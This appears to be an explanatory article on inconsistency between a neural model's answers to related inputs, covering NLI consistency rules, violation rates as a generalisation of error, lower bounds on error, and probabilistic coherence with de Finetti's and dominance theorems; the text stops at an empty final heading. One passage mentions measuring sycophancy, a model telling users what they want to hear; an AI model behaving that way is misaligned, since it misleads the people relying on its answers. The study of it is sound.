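# Inconsistency between a neural model's answers to related examples, as a form of prediction error

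## What does it mean for a model's predictions to be inconsistent?

A neural model's predictions are inconsistent when its answers to two or more related inputs cannot all be correct. Inputs are related when the correct answer to one limits the correct answers to the others, as with a statement and its negation, or two wordings of the same question. Standard tests grade each input separately, so a model can score well on them and still contradict itself. In 2019, researchers at the University of Utah proposed a definition of inconsistency that includes ordinary prediction error as a special case, and others have since applied the idea to language models and to probabilities.

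*A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) introduces the problem with three sentences: "John is on a train to Berlin" (P), "John is travelling to Berlin" (H) and "John is having lunch in Berlin" (Z). Anyone on a train to Berlin is travelling there, so P guarantees H. Someone still travelling to Berlin is not yet having lunch there, so H rules out Z. P therefore rules out Z as well. If a model predicts that P guarantees H and that H rules out Z, but that P does not rule out Z, its three predictions cannot all be right. The researchers found this inconsistency in a real model, a 2016 attention network with newer word representations, which anyone could query through an online demo. It predicted the expected relations between P and H and between H and Z, but did not predict a contradiction between P and Z.

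### Natural language inference

The judgements about John are examples of natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. Entailment means the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, contradiction means it must be false, and neutral means the premise doesn't determine which. For instance, P entails H, but if the two sentences are swapped, the label is neutral, because a man travelling to Berlin may be driving.

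Whether two sentences contradict each other depends on a convention about what they describe. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) discusses two sentences about a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. They contradict each other if both report the same sinking, and are neutral if they may report different ones. Crowd workers for the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), a standard collection of about 570,000 labelled pairs, had to assume that both sentences describe the same event (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018, *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*). The Berlin rule needs the same convention. If John may take the train on Monday and eat in Berlin on Tuesday, H and Z no longer conflict.

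An NLI classifier turns the two sentences into lists of numbers, passes these through its layers and produces three scores, one per label. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all three. *Neural Learning with Logic for Data Efficiency* (Li, 2022) describes this step for a close relative of the network in the Berlin test. For example, scores of 1 for entailment, 0 for neutral and −1 for contradiction become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model outputs the most probable label, here entailment.

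Accuracy is the share of examples in a test set, held out from training, on which the model's answer matches the annotators' label. Each pair of sentences is scored separately, so accuracy can miss inconsistencies between answers. Li and colleagues tested a classifier that used BERT, a pretrained language network from 2018, and scored about 90% on the SNLI test set. They gave it unlabeled triples of sentences (P, H and Z) and looked at those where the model answered that P entailed H and H contradicted Z. In about 46% of these, the model did not find that P contradicted Z, although this follows from its other two answers.

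### Kinds of consistency rule

A consistency rule states which combinations of answers to related inputs can be correct together. It usually has the form "if L holds, then R holds", where L and R are statements about the model's answers. The Berlin rule is E(P,H) ∧ C(H,Z) → C(P,Z), where E means entailment, C means contradiction and ∧ means "and".

The simplest kind of rule requires a model to give the same answer to two wordings of one question. A model that answers yes to "Is it true that cats are mammals?" must also answer yes when asked whether the statement "cats are mammals" is accurate. This example comes from *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026).

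A model should give opposite answers to a true-or-false question and its negation. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which LLaMA-2 70B, a language model from Meta, answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?" If a test also allows the answer "cannot be determined", that answer should stay the same when the question is negated.

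An implication rule may hold in only one direction. A model that accepts that a material is iron must also accept that it is metal, but it can consistently accept that a material is metal and deny that it is iron. Related questions can also take different kinds of answers. Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh argue in *Are Red Roses Red?* that a system that answers "red" to "What color is the rose?" deserves a penalty if it answers "no" to "Is the rose red?"

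Symmetry rules apply to relations that hold in both directions or in neither. If "the shop is open" contradicts "the shop is shut", the second also contradicts the first, so an NLI model should label the pair a contradiction in either order. Entailment is not symmetric in this way. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), language models violated the symmetry of contradiction on about one in ten pairs of mathematical sentences, less often than human annotators had in an earlier corpus.

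Transitivity rules link three answers. Macaw, a question-answering model, answered yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and to "Does a bird have feet?", but no to "Does a sparrow have feet?", in another case that Cheng and colleagues cite. The Berlin rule is of this kind too. P, H and Z form three pairs (P with H, H with Z, P with Z), and three possible labels for each pair give 27 combinations. Li and colleagues state four rules, which between them exclude six of the 27:

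- If P entails H and H entails Z, then P entails Z. This excludes two combinations, those with contradiction or neutral for P and Z.
- If P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z. This is the Berlin rule, and it also excludes two.
- If P is neutral towards H and H entails Z, then P does not contradict Z. This excludes one, because P and H can be true together and Z is true whenever H is.
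- If P is neutral towards H and H contradicts Z, then P does not entail Z. This excludes the last one.

When a model gives probabilities instead of labels, the rules become equations and inequalities. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, as must the probabilities of a set of labels of which exactly one applies. A statement may not be more probable than something it implies. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a system that puts the probability that a claim has support at 0.7 and the probability that it lacks support at 0.6, a total of 1.3. A set of probabilities is coherent if they could all come from one probability measure, and incoherent otherwise. Unlike a clash between labels, incoherence comes in degrees, so a total of 1.02 is a much smaller failure than a total of 1.3.

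### What counts as a model's belief

Many researchers, including the Utah group, describe inconsistent answers as inconsistent beliefs. For measurement, it is enough to define a model's belief as the answer or probability that a stated procedure, called the readout, extracts from the model. This definition leaves open whether a model believes anything in the way a person does.

A report of a model's inconsistency needs to state the readout, meaning how the probabilities were obtained, because two readouts of the same model can disagree. Li, He and Li asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not, for 480 such pairs of questions. They used two readouts: the probability the network assigned to "yes" as the first word of its reply, relative to "no", and probabilities the model wrote out as numbers. The probabilities of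 a statement and its negation should sum to 1, but the sum was off by an average of 0.293 with first-word probabilities and 0.122 with written ones. The weights and questions were the same for both readouts, so this model's incoherence can't be given as a single figure.

Word probabilities are also easy to misread, because a language model divides its probability among all the words that could come next. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson et al., 2026) examines how a small model, SmolLM2-135M, continues "A computer is not an". "Airplane" makes the sentence true, but its probability was only 0.0055, partly because about fifty words were plausible there. This figure measures how likely "airplane" is relative to the other words. It does not directly measure whether the model treats the sentence as true. After "A computer is an", the probability of "airplane"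 was about 0.00003, and the difference between the two figures is more informative than either alone.

### Error, calibration and random variation

A model's predictions are inconsistent when its answers to related examples conflict with each other under some rule. Finding an inconsistency requires only the rule, whereas finding an error in a single answer requires the correct label. (The 2019 definition covers both by treating each correct label as another rule.) A model can be wrong without being inconsistent. For example, if it denied that an albatross is an organism and affirmed that an albatross is not an organism, both answers would be wrong, but they would agree with each other.

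The opposite case, high accuracy with frequent contradictions, still occurs in recent models. Gu and Chen wrote 350 questions and four reformulations of each, and tested several language models on them in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right for only 60.3% of them. A model could fail this stricter test while being consistent, by giving the same wrong answer to all five versions, but few of GPT-5.4-mini's failures can be of that kind. For 38.6% of the questions, it was right on the original and wrong on at least one reformulation, so its answers conflicted. The problem varies greatly between models. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was optimised for reasoning, got all five versions right for 96.9% of the questions.

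A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the claims to which it gives 0.7 are true. Calibration is a property of averages over many claims, so a calibrated model can still be incoherent on every one of them. Suppose that half of 100 claims are true. When asked whether each claim is true, a model always answers 0.5, which is calibrated. When asked whether each claim is false, it answers 0.8 for fifty claims, of which forty are false, and 0.2 for the other fifty, of which ten are false. These answers are also calibrated, but the two probabilities for each claim add up to either 1.3 or 0.7 instead of 1. A model can also be coherent without being calibrated. If it gave 0.9 to each of the 100 claims and 0.1 to each negation, every pair would add up to 1, but only half of the claims given 0.9 would be true.

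The Brier score for a claim is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A probability of 0.7 scores 0.09 on a true claim and 0.49 on a false one. The incoherent model with the 100 claims has an average Brier score of 0.25 on the question "is it true?" and 0.16 on the question "is it false?", so its measured quality depends on the wording of the question.

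Language models usually pick each word at random in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In their survey *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) distinguish tests that reword the input from tests that repeat it. They warn that repeated sampling at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more frequent, can exaggerate inconsistency. Random variation can also be mistaken for incoherence, because fluctuating probabilities for a statement and its negation will rarely add up to exactly 1 even if their long-run averages do.

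Li, He and Li put every question twice to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, to measure how much its answers fluctuate. From the differences between repeats they estimated a noise floor, which is the violation that a coherent model with the same fluctuations would show. Jev's actual violation was about five times as large. Gu and Chen set the temperature to 0 for GPT-5.4-mini, so that it took the most likely word at each step, so random sampling probably doesn't explain its contradictions.

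"Self-consistency" is also the name of a decoding method in which a model works through one question many times and the most frequent final answer is selected. This reduces random variation on that question, but it does not compare answers to different questions, so the selected answers can contradict each other. For example, if 31 of 40 samples answer yes to "Is an albatross an organism?" and 25 of 40 answer yes to "Is an albatross not an organism?", the method selects yes for both. Cheng and colleagues mention the term as a name for reasoning without self-contradiction, and Novikova and colleagues describe work in which it means that a model's explanations stay stable across similar inputs.

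## In what sense is inconsistency a generalisation of prediction error?

Li and colleagues treat a correct label as a consistency rule. A label allows only one answer to a single example, whereas a rule such as the Berlin rule excludes some combinations of answers to several examples. Because both have the same logical form, one formula can count violations of either. When all the rules are labels, the formula gives the ordinary error rate.

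### Labels as rules

The framework starts from a dataset D of tuples, where each tuple x contains one or more related examples, such as a sentence pair and the same pair in reverse order. The framework expresses all knowledge about the correct answers as "if L, then R" rules, written L(x) → R(x). In the Berlin rule, x is the triple of sentences, L is E(P,H) ∧ C(H,Z) and R is C(P,Z).

A label has no "if" part, so its L is ⊤, which stands for a statement that is always true. If annotators label x as Y*, the rule is ⊤ → Y*(x). An arrow statement is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false, so a model breaks this rule exactly when it answers anything other than Y*.

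Li and colleagues define two rates. The global violation rate, ρ, is the share of all tuples on which the model breaks at least one rule. The conditional violation rate, τ, has the same numerator, but its denominator includes only the tuples on which the "if" part of at least one rule holds:

ρ = Σ [ ⋁ ¬(L(x) → R(x)) ] / |D|

τ = Σ [ ⋁ ¬(L(x) → R(x)) ] / Σ [ ⋁ L(x) ]

The sums run over the tuples in D, and |D| is the number of tuples. The sign ⋁ means "for at least one rule", ¬ means "not", and a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A model can break a rule only where the "if" part holds, so τ is never smaller than ρ.

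To prove that both rates generalise prediction error, suppose D consists of N single examples, each with a label, and there are no other rules.

1. The "if" part of every rule is ⊤, which holds on every example. The denominator of τ is therefore N, the same as that of ρ, and the two rates are equal.
2. The model breaks the rule for an example exactly when its answer differs from the label. The numerator is therefore the number of wrong answers.
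3. Both rates equal the number of wrong answers divided by N, which is the error rate. A model with 90% accuracy has ρ = τ = 10%.

The proof requires each tuple to hold only one labelled example. If a tuple holds several, a single wrong answer makes the whole tuple a violation, so ρ can exceed the error rate. With ten labelled examples per tuple and independent errors on 10% of them, ρ would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Gu and Chen's test, which has five versions of each question, fits this pattern. GPT-5.4, the full-size version of GPT-5.4-mini, answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 86.6% of them, so ρ is 13.4%.

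### The symmetry rule on 100,000 pairs

The symmetry rule for contradiction, C(P,H) ↔ C(H,P), needs no labelled examples. The double arrow stands for two arrow rules, one in each direction. Li and colleagues drew 100,000 pairs of sentences from photo captions and ran a BERT classifier on each pair in both orders. In the table, the rows show the classifier's label for (P,H) and the columns show its label for (H,P).

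| | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Entailment** | 4,649 | 1,491 | 14,708 |
| **Contradiction** | 1,508 | 10,712 | 6,459 |
| **Neutral** | 14,609 | 6,633 | 39,231 |

The classifier broke the rule wherever it predicted a contradiction in only one order. That happened on 1,491 + 1,508 + 6,459 + 6,633 = 16,091 pairs, so ρ is 16.1%. On another 10,712 pairs it predicted a contradiction in both orders, as the rule requires. The "if" part of at least one arrow rule therefore held on 26,803 pairs, and τ is 16,091 / 26,803, or 60%.

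Li and colleagues describe τ as the chance that, after predicting a contradiction on one order, the model makes an inconsistent judgement on the other. That chance is lower than τ. Counting both orders, the classifier predicted a contradiction 37,515 times, and 16,091 of these predictions (43%) lacked a matching contradiction in the other order. The chance is lower because a pair with a predicted contradiction in both orders contains two such predictions but adds only one to the denominator of τ.

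The table comes from a single training run. Averages over three runs are similar and also cover transitivity, which Li and colleagues measured on 100,000 triples of captions. They trained the models on SNLI and MultiNLI together; MultiNLI is a broader corpus of the same kind. The comparison model was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word.

| Model and share of training labels | Symmetry ρ | Symmetry τ | Transitivity ρ | Transitivity τ |
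|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 5% | 25.3% | 62.4% | 4.8% | 14.8% |
| BERT, 100% | 18.1% | 59.6% | 4.5% | 14.8% |
| LSTM, 5% | 25.8% | 69.5% | 9.9% | 21.0% |
| LSTM, 100% | 16.8% | 53.6% | 5.3% | 16.0% |

Prediction error and inconsistency share a formula, but one can fall while the other stays the same. Training BERT on twenty times as many labels raised its accuracy on SNLI from 84.6% to 90.1%, but its conditional rate for transitivity stayed at 14.8%. With all the labels, BERT was no more consistent than the LSTM on symmetry and only slightly more consistent on transitivity. These results are from 2019, and both networks are far weaker than current language models.

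### Why one rate is not enough

A classifier that answers "neutral" to everything never breaks the symmetry rule, because it never predicts a contradiction. It never breaks the four transitivity rules either, since each applies only if the model has predicted an entailment or a contradiction between H and Z. Its ρ is therefore 0 for both kinds of rule. Its τ is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined and so shows that no rule ever applied. This matters in practice because, as Li and colleagues note, training on the rules without any labels can push every prediction towards neutral.

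A low τ is not enough to show that a model is good either. A classifier that answers "contradiction" to everything has ρ = 0 and τ = 0 on the symmetry rule, which applies to every pair. Comparing their answers with the labels reveals that both classifiers are poor, because each is wrong two-thirds of the time on a test set with equal numbers of the three labels.

Li and colleagues report accuracy separately from the two violation rates. Merging labels and other rules into a single rate would not help. If every tuple contained a labelled example, the "if" part of some rule would hold for every tuple, and τ would equal ρ.

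### The effect of the sample and the set of rules

ρ equals τ multiplied by the share of tuples to which some rule applies, so the ratio between the two rates depends on the sample. For the symmetry table, that share is 26.8% and τ is 60%, which makes ρ 16.1%. Adding another 100,000 pairs of unrelated sentences, all of which the classifier called neutral in both orders, would halve ρ to 8% and leave τ at 60%. If the sample instead included only pairs with at least one predicted contradiction, ρ would rise to 60%. The classifier is the same in all three cases, so a value of ρ means little without a description of how the researchers chose the tuples.

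Adding a rule cannot lower ρ, because each new rule is another way for a tuple to fail. It can lower τ, however, so a single τ for "transitivity" can be low even when the model breaks one of the rules half the time. BERT broke the Berlin rule on 49.6% of the triples it applied to, in line with the 46% reported earlier. It broke the rule that two entailments make a third on 16.0%, and the two rules that begin with a neutral pair on 9.0% and 9.3%. The combined τ was only about 15%, because those last two rules applied to roughly three times as many triples as the other two.

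### Scoring whole sets of outputs

Rules about labels do not directly cover free text, where two answers can conflict without sharing any fixed vocabulary. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a more general measure, a function φ that takes a set of inputs together with the model's outputs and returns a higher number for more consistent outputs. The quantity of interest is its expected value,

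E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)],

where each output yᵢ comes from the model's own distribution over answers to xᵢ. The function can be graded, so it could also score degrees of incoherence between probabilities.

One simple form of φ depends on a relation A between the inputs and a relation S that the outputs must then satisfy:

φ = 1[A(x₁, …, xₙ) → S(y₁, …, yₙ)] − 1.

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so φ is 0 for consistent outputs and −1 for inconsistent ones. Pres and colleagues apply it to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In that case, A holds between two requests that differ only in the preference the user reveals, and S requires the two answers to mean the same thing.

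The 2019 definition is a special case. Let A hold for every tuple in D, and let S be the full list of rules L → R joined by "and". Then φ is −1 on each tuple where the model breaks a rule and 0 on every other tuple. For a model that always gives the same answer to the same input, the average of φ over D is −ρ. If each tuple is one labelled example, this average is minus the error rate. The conditional rate τ is instead the ratio of two averages, one for broken rules and one for "if" parts that hold, because its denominator depends on the model's answers.

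The "if" part of the old rule concerns outputs, so this translation puts it inside S. Leaving it out can make the rule too strict. In an example about factual knowledge, Pres and colleagues require that if two statements contradict each other, the model's verdicts on them must contradict each other too. This works in their example because the model has just learned that the first statement is true. But two contradictory statements can both be false. If a boat sank in the Indian Ocean, "it sank in the Pacific" and "it sank in the Atlantic" are both false. The rule "if the model accepts the first statement, it rejects the second" allows the model to reject both.

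### What a violation leaves open

Inconsistency generalises error in the mathematical sense, because a set of labels is a special case of a set of rules. However, inconsistency lacks some familiar properties of error.

A label shows which answer is wrong and what the right one is, but a violation of a valid rule shows only that at least one of several answers is wrong. The model in the Berlin example could have restored consistency by changing any of its three answers, for example by denying that being on a train to Berlin means travelling there. Only someone who understands the sentences can tell that its third answer was the mistake.

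Richardson and colleagues provide a way to quantify this difference. They measure how informative a rule is in bits, as −log₂ of the share of all possible combinations of answers that the rule allows. They prove that the most informative satisfiable rules are those that allow exactly one combination, as a complete set of labels does. Their proof covers statements that are either true or false, but the same count works for the three NLI labels. Labels for all three pairs in a triple allow 1 of 27 combinations, which is 4.75 bits. The four transitivity rules together allow 21 of 27, which is 0.36 bits.

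Correcting an answer reduces errors but can increase violations. Suppose two sentences contradict each other and a model labels them neutral in both orders. It has made two errors and no violations. If further training corrects its answer for one order, it has one error and one violation. So ρ can rise even as the model becomes more accurate.

### Logical rules and plausible labels

A violation implies an error only if the rule is valid for the labels in use. In formal semantics, P entails H only if there is no possible world where P holds and H fails. Many NLI datasets use a looser standard. Under an influential definition from 2005, P entails H if a typical reader of P would infer that H is "most likely true". Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*, illustrate the difference with a woman cutting a tomato. Most people would probably infer that she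 is slicing it, but a logician would answer "neutral", because she may be cutting it into squares. They also describe a project that collected new judgements on more than 4,000 sentence pairs, in which a significant number of the original majority labels no longer had a majority. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls relying on majority judgement "entailment by democracy" and objects that it provides no norm for deciding whether an inference is correct.

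Inferences that are only likely are not always transitive. "The animal is a penguin" entails "the animal is a bird", and a typical reader would infer from "the animal is a bird" that the animal can fly. But "the animal is a penguin" contradicts "the animal can fly". All three labels are right by the "most likely true" standard, yet together they break the first transitivity rule. A model that reproduced them perfectly would have no errors and a ρ above zero, so inconsistency on labels of this kind is not a sign of error.

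Human labels do break the rules in practice. Kalouli, Real and de Paiva, in *Correcting Contradictions*, examined SICK, a corpus in which crowd workers had labelled 9,840 sentence pairs in both directions. In 611 pairs, one sentence was labelled as contradicting the other but not the reverse, which is a ρ of 6.2% for the symmetry rule. (This figure is not comparable with the one in ten, 49 of 495, that *Math Natural Language Inference* found for language models, because that is a share of contradictions only.) Each worker saw a pair in one direction only, so the conflicts were between different workers. The researchers attribute 520 of the 611 conflicts to flaws in the corpus's design, mainly the same ambiguity as in the sinking-boat example. For instance, it is unclear whether two sentences about "a fearful little boy", one on a climbing wall and one on the ground, describe the same boy.

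The instructions for SNLI were stricter, and asked for captions that were "definitely" true or false of a photo. Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Reverse-engineering NLI*, worked out which consistency rules follow from three exact readings of its labels:

- On the first reading, "P entails H" is the plain "if P then H" of propositional logic. This leaves no room for the neutral label, because in that logic either "if P then H" or "if P then not H" is always true.
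- On the strict reading, P entails H if no possible situation makes P true and H false, and P contradicts H if no possible situation makes both true. The symmetry rule and all four transitivity rules hold.
- The last reading adds to the strict one that P itself must be possible for either label to apply, as is natural for the caption of a real photo. The transitivity rules still hold, but symmetry fails when H could not be true in any situation.

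They then tested a classifier based on RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, on new pairs built from examples that it had labelled correctly. The four transitivity rules held in 96.8% to 99.7% of cases. Symmetry held less often. Of 3,023 contradictions, only 79.5% were still contradictions when reversed, and 20.1% became neutral. Blanck and colleagues take this as some evidence that the classifier had learned the reading on which P must be possible. Under that reading, however, symmetry can fail only if H is impossible, and few sentences written about everyday photos are likely to be. Their manual check suggests a simpler cause. In 25 of 50 reversed pairs that became neutral, the premise mentioned, for example, "the man" and the hypothesis "a man", which leaves it unclear whether they are the same person. This was true of only 8 of 50 pairs that remained contradictions.

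The Berlin rule failed in 1.7% of cases in this test, compared with about half in 2019. The newer classifier may be better, but the sentences were also very different. Li and colleagues combined random captions, while Blanck and colleagues extended existing SNLI examples with a sentence that a language model had written to fit. Blanck and colleagues also counted only cases where the classifier had got both original labels right.

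Some published rules are invalid even by strict logic. Blanck and colleagues criticise a 2022 benchmark for the rule that if P entails H and P contradicts Z, then H contradicts Z. "John is on a train" entails "John is travelling" and contradicts "John is driving", but "John is travelling" doesn't contradict "John is driving", because someone who is driving is also travelling. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) splits a hypothesis into simpler statements and links their labels to the label of the whole. One of its rules is that if P contradicts the whole hypothesis, P must contradict at least one of the parts. But "exactly one of the two lamps is on" contradicts "the left lamp is on and the right lamp is on" while being neutral towards each half, so a model that labels all three pairs correctly breaks the rule.

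## What does an inconsistency prove about accuracy?

If the correct answers satisfy a consistency rule, each violation proves that the model got at least one answer wrong. The violation rate, which can be measured without labels, therefore sets a minimum for the error rate. It sets no maximum, because a model can be consistent and wrong. Finding a maximum requires extra assumptions, for example that different classifiers make mistakes independently. For probabilities there is a similar minimum, and a theorem that every incoherent set of probabilities scores worse than some coherent set, whatever turns out to be true.

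### A minimum error rate

Suppose every tuple in a dataset D contains k examples, and the correct answers obey the rules on every tuple.

1. If all k answers to a tuple are correct, they obey the rules. So a tuple on which the model breaks a rule contains at least one wrong answer.
2. The model breaks a rule on ρ|D| tuples, so it gives at least ρ|D| wrong answers.
3. It gives k|D| answers in total, so its error rate is at least ρ/k.

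The BERT classifier of Li and colleagues gave two answers for each of 100,000 caption pairs, and broke the symmetry rule on 16,091 pairs. At least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 8.0% of the 200,000 answers are wrong, although nobody had labelled the pairs.

On the tuples to which a rule applies, the same argument gives a minimum error rate of τ/k. For BERT, τ was 60%, so at least 30% of its answers are wrong on the pairs where it predicted a contradiction in at least one order. This is compatible with its 90% accuracy on SNLI because the minimum holds only for the examples in the sample, and random pairs of captions differ from the SNLI test set.

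The true error rate can be much higher than ρ/k, which counts one error per violation and none elsewhere. Under some rules, a single violation can prove more than one error. If a model answers yes to three wordings of a question and no to two others, at least two of its five answers are wrong. In general, when k answers should all be the same, the number of errors is at least k minus the size of the largest group of matching answers.

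When tuples share examples, one mistake can cause many violations. Suppose a model wrongly answers that P entails H, and this answer belongs to 100 triples, each with a different third sentence. Even if its other 200 answers are right, the model can break a rule on all 100 triples. The bound then gives a minimum error rate of 33%, although only one of the 201 distinct answers is wrong. The 33% is correct only if each answer is counted once for every triple it belongs to.

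If the correct answers break the rule on a share δ of the tuples, the minimum falls to (ρ − δ)/k. For example, if the symmetry rule were false for 4% of the caption pairs, the minimum for BERT would be about 6% instead of 8%.

A similar bound applies to repeated answers to a single question. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) compares the outputs of several programs that language models wrote for the same task, using the same inputs. If two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong. The probability that two independently sampled programs disagree is therefore at most twice the probability that a single sampled program is wrong, which is the ρ/k bound with k = 2. The theorem assumes that every input has exactly one correct output. This assumption fails if a task asks for any two numbers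 that add up to ten, because two correct programs can then disagree.

### Consistent but wrong

A model can satisfy a rule perfectly while getting every answer wrong. For example, a classifier that labels every true contradiction "neutral" and every other pair "contradiction" has an error rate of 100%. But sentences that contradict each other do so in either order, so the classifier never predicts a contradiction in only one order, and its ρ for the symmetry rule is 0.

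Additional rules can reveal errors in some models of this kind. A model that reverses the correct answer to every yes-or-no question never breaks the negation rule, because reversing two opposite answers leaves them opposite. But it does break implication rules. Asked about a piece of copper, it would say that the material is iron and not metal.

Even a complete set of logical rules can't detect every error, because any answers that could all be true together satisfy the rules. A model that answered every question as if the year were 1900 could be consistent and still be wrong about who governs each country today.

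Valentin and colleagues tested 16 language models on two standard sets of programming tasks, MBPP and HumanEval, sampling ten programs per task. Disagreement between programs revealed 69% of the tasks with errors on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. In the remaining third or so, the programs agreed but were wrong. Sampling 50 programs instead of ten raised the detection rate by only eight percentage points.

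### Two routes to one probability

A model's answers often provide two routes to the same probability. One is to ask for it directly, and the other is to calculate it from the model's other answers. Let a and b be the two results and p the correct probability. By the triangle inequality,

|a − b| ≤ |a − p| + |b − p|.

If a model estimates the same probability in two ways, the gap between the estimates cannot exceed the sum of their errors, so at least one estimate is off by at least half the gap. For example, a system might give a probability of 0.7 that a claim has support and 0.6 that it lacks support. The second answer implies a probability of 0.4 for support, which leaves a gap of 0.3. Whatever the correct probability is, either 0.7 or 0.4 is off by at least 0.15.

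*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) applies this bound to questions whose correct probabilities can be calculated exactly. In one type of question, the model reads reports about a claim, along with each source's past record, and must infer whether a source is careful or careless. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.7 that the source is careful, 0.8 that the claim is true if the source is careful, and 0.3 that the claim is true if the source is careless. These answers imply a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65 that the claim is true. If the model answers 0.6 when asked directly, the gap is 0.05.

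Potash tested seven models from 2026 and measured the gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), to which the triangle inequality also applies. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the smallest average gap, 0.08, or about 1.5 percentage points. Its direct answers differed from the correct ones by an average of 0.34, about four times the gap. So the gap can be small even when the errors are much larger, as when the programs agreed on a wrong output.

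A gap between a model's direct and calculated answers doesn't show which is less accurate. On the questions where Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a gap above 0.5, its direct answers were off by an average of 1.68, compared with 1.25 for its calculated answers. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, the direct answers were more accurate, off by an average of 0.89 compared with 1.41.

### De Finetti's theorem

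The triangle inequality compares a model's probabilities with the correct ones. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti found a way to criticise incoherent probabilities without knowing the correct ones. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts*, describe his two tests for a set of probabilities, also called a forecast:

- **Betting:** no finite set of bets at the forecaster's own probabilities loses money whatever happens. Such a set of bets is a sure loss, or Dutch book.
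- **Scoring:** no rival forecast has a lower total Brier score whatever happens.

De Finetti proved that the two tests are equivalent. A forecast passes both if it is coherent and fails both otherwise. Schervish and colleagues show that the tests can give different results when they combine infinitely many claims, but a test set is always finite.

De Finetti also described coherence geometrically. For n claims, each possible outcome is a list of n numbers, with 1 for each true claim and 0 for each false one. A forecast is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of these lists. For a claim and its negation, the possible outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their weighted averages are the pairs of probabilities that add up to 1. If the first claim implies the second, the possible outcomes are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and their weighted averages are the pairs in which the first claim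 is no more probable than the second.

### The dominance theorem

The Brier score is an example of a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule gives a penalty for each combination of a stated probability and an outcome. It is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they actually hold, and by no other answer. In symbols, if s(1, x) is the penalty for stating x when the claim is true and s(0, x) is the penalty when it is false, then

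p·s(1, x) + (1 − p)·s(0, x)

must be smallest at x = p, and only there, for every p between 0 and 1.

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) illustrates proper scoring with a forecaster who thinks a claim has a probability of 0.6. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the forecaster's expected score is 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.2425 for stating 0.65. The absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome is not a proper score, because it rewards exaggeration: the expected penalty is 0.48 for stating 0.6 but 0.47 for stating 0.65.

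Predd and colleagues proved that the result about Brier scores holds for every continuous proper scoring rule:

- If a forecast is incoherent, some coherent forecast has a lower total penalty in every possible outcome.
- If a forecast is coherent, no other forecast does at least as well in every possible outcome.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to both a claim and its negation. The table compares the model's Brier scores with those of the coherent forecast that assigns 0.5 to each.

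| Forecast and outcome | Score on the claim | Score on the negation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6, claim true | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 and 0.6, claim false | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5, claim true or false | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Changing both answers to 0.5 lowers the total from 0.52 to 0.50 whether the claim or its negation is true, but it improves only one of the two answers. If the claim is true, the score on the claim worsens from 0.16 to 0.25, and the score on the negation improves by more, from 0.36 to 0.25.

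In the proof for the Brier score, the forecast and each possible outcome are points in space, and the total score is the squared distance between the forecast and the actual outcome. The coherent forecasts form a convex set, which is a set that contains the line segment between any two of its points. Moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest coherent one therefore brings it closer to every point in the set, including every possible outcome. The squared distance falls by at least the square of the distance moved, which in the example is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. For other proper scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a more general measure called a Bregman divergence.

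If a model's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1 + d, subtracting d/2 from each lowers their total Brier score by exactly d²/2, whatever the correct labels are. In the experiment by Li, He and Li described earlier, the sum of Qwen3.8-27B's first-word probabilities differed from 1 by an average of 0.293. The average of the squares is never less than the square of the average, so the correction would lower the total score by an average of at least 0.293²/2, or 0.043, per pair of questions. When the model wrote out its probabilities as numbers, the average difference was 0.122, so the guaranteed reduction is only 0.007.

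### Limits of the dominance theorem

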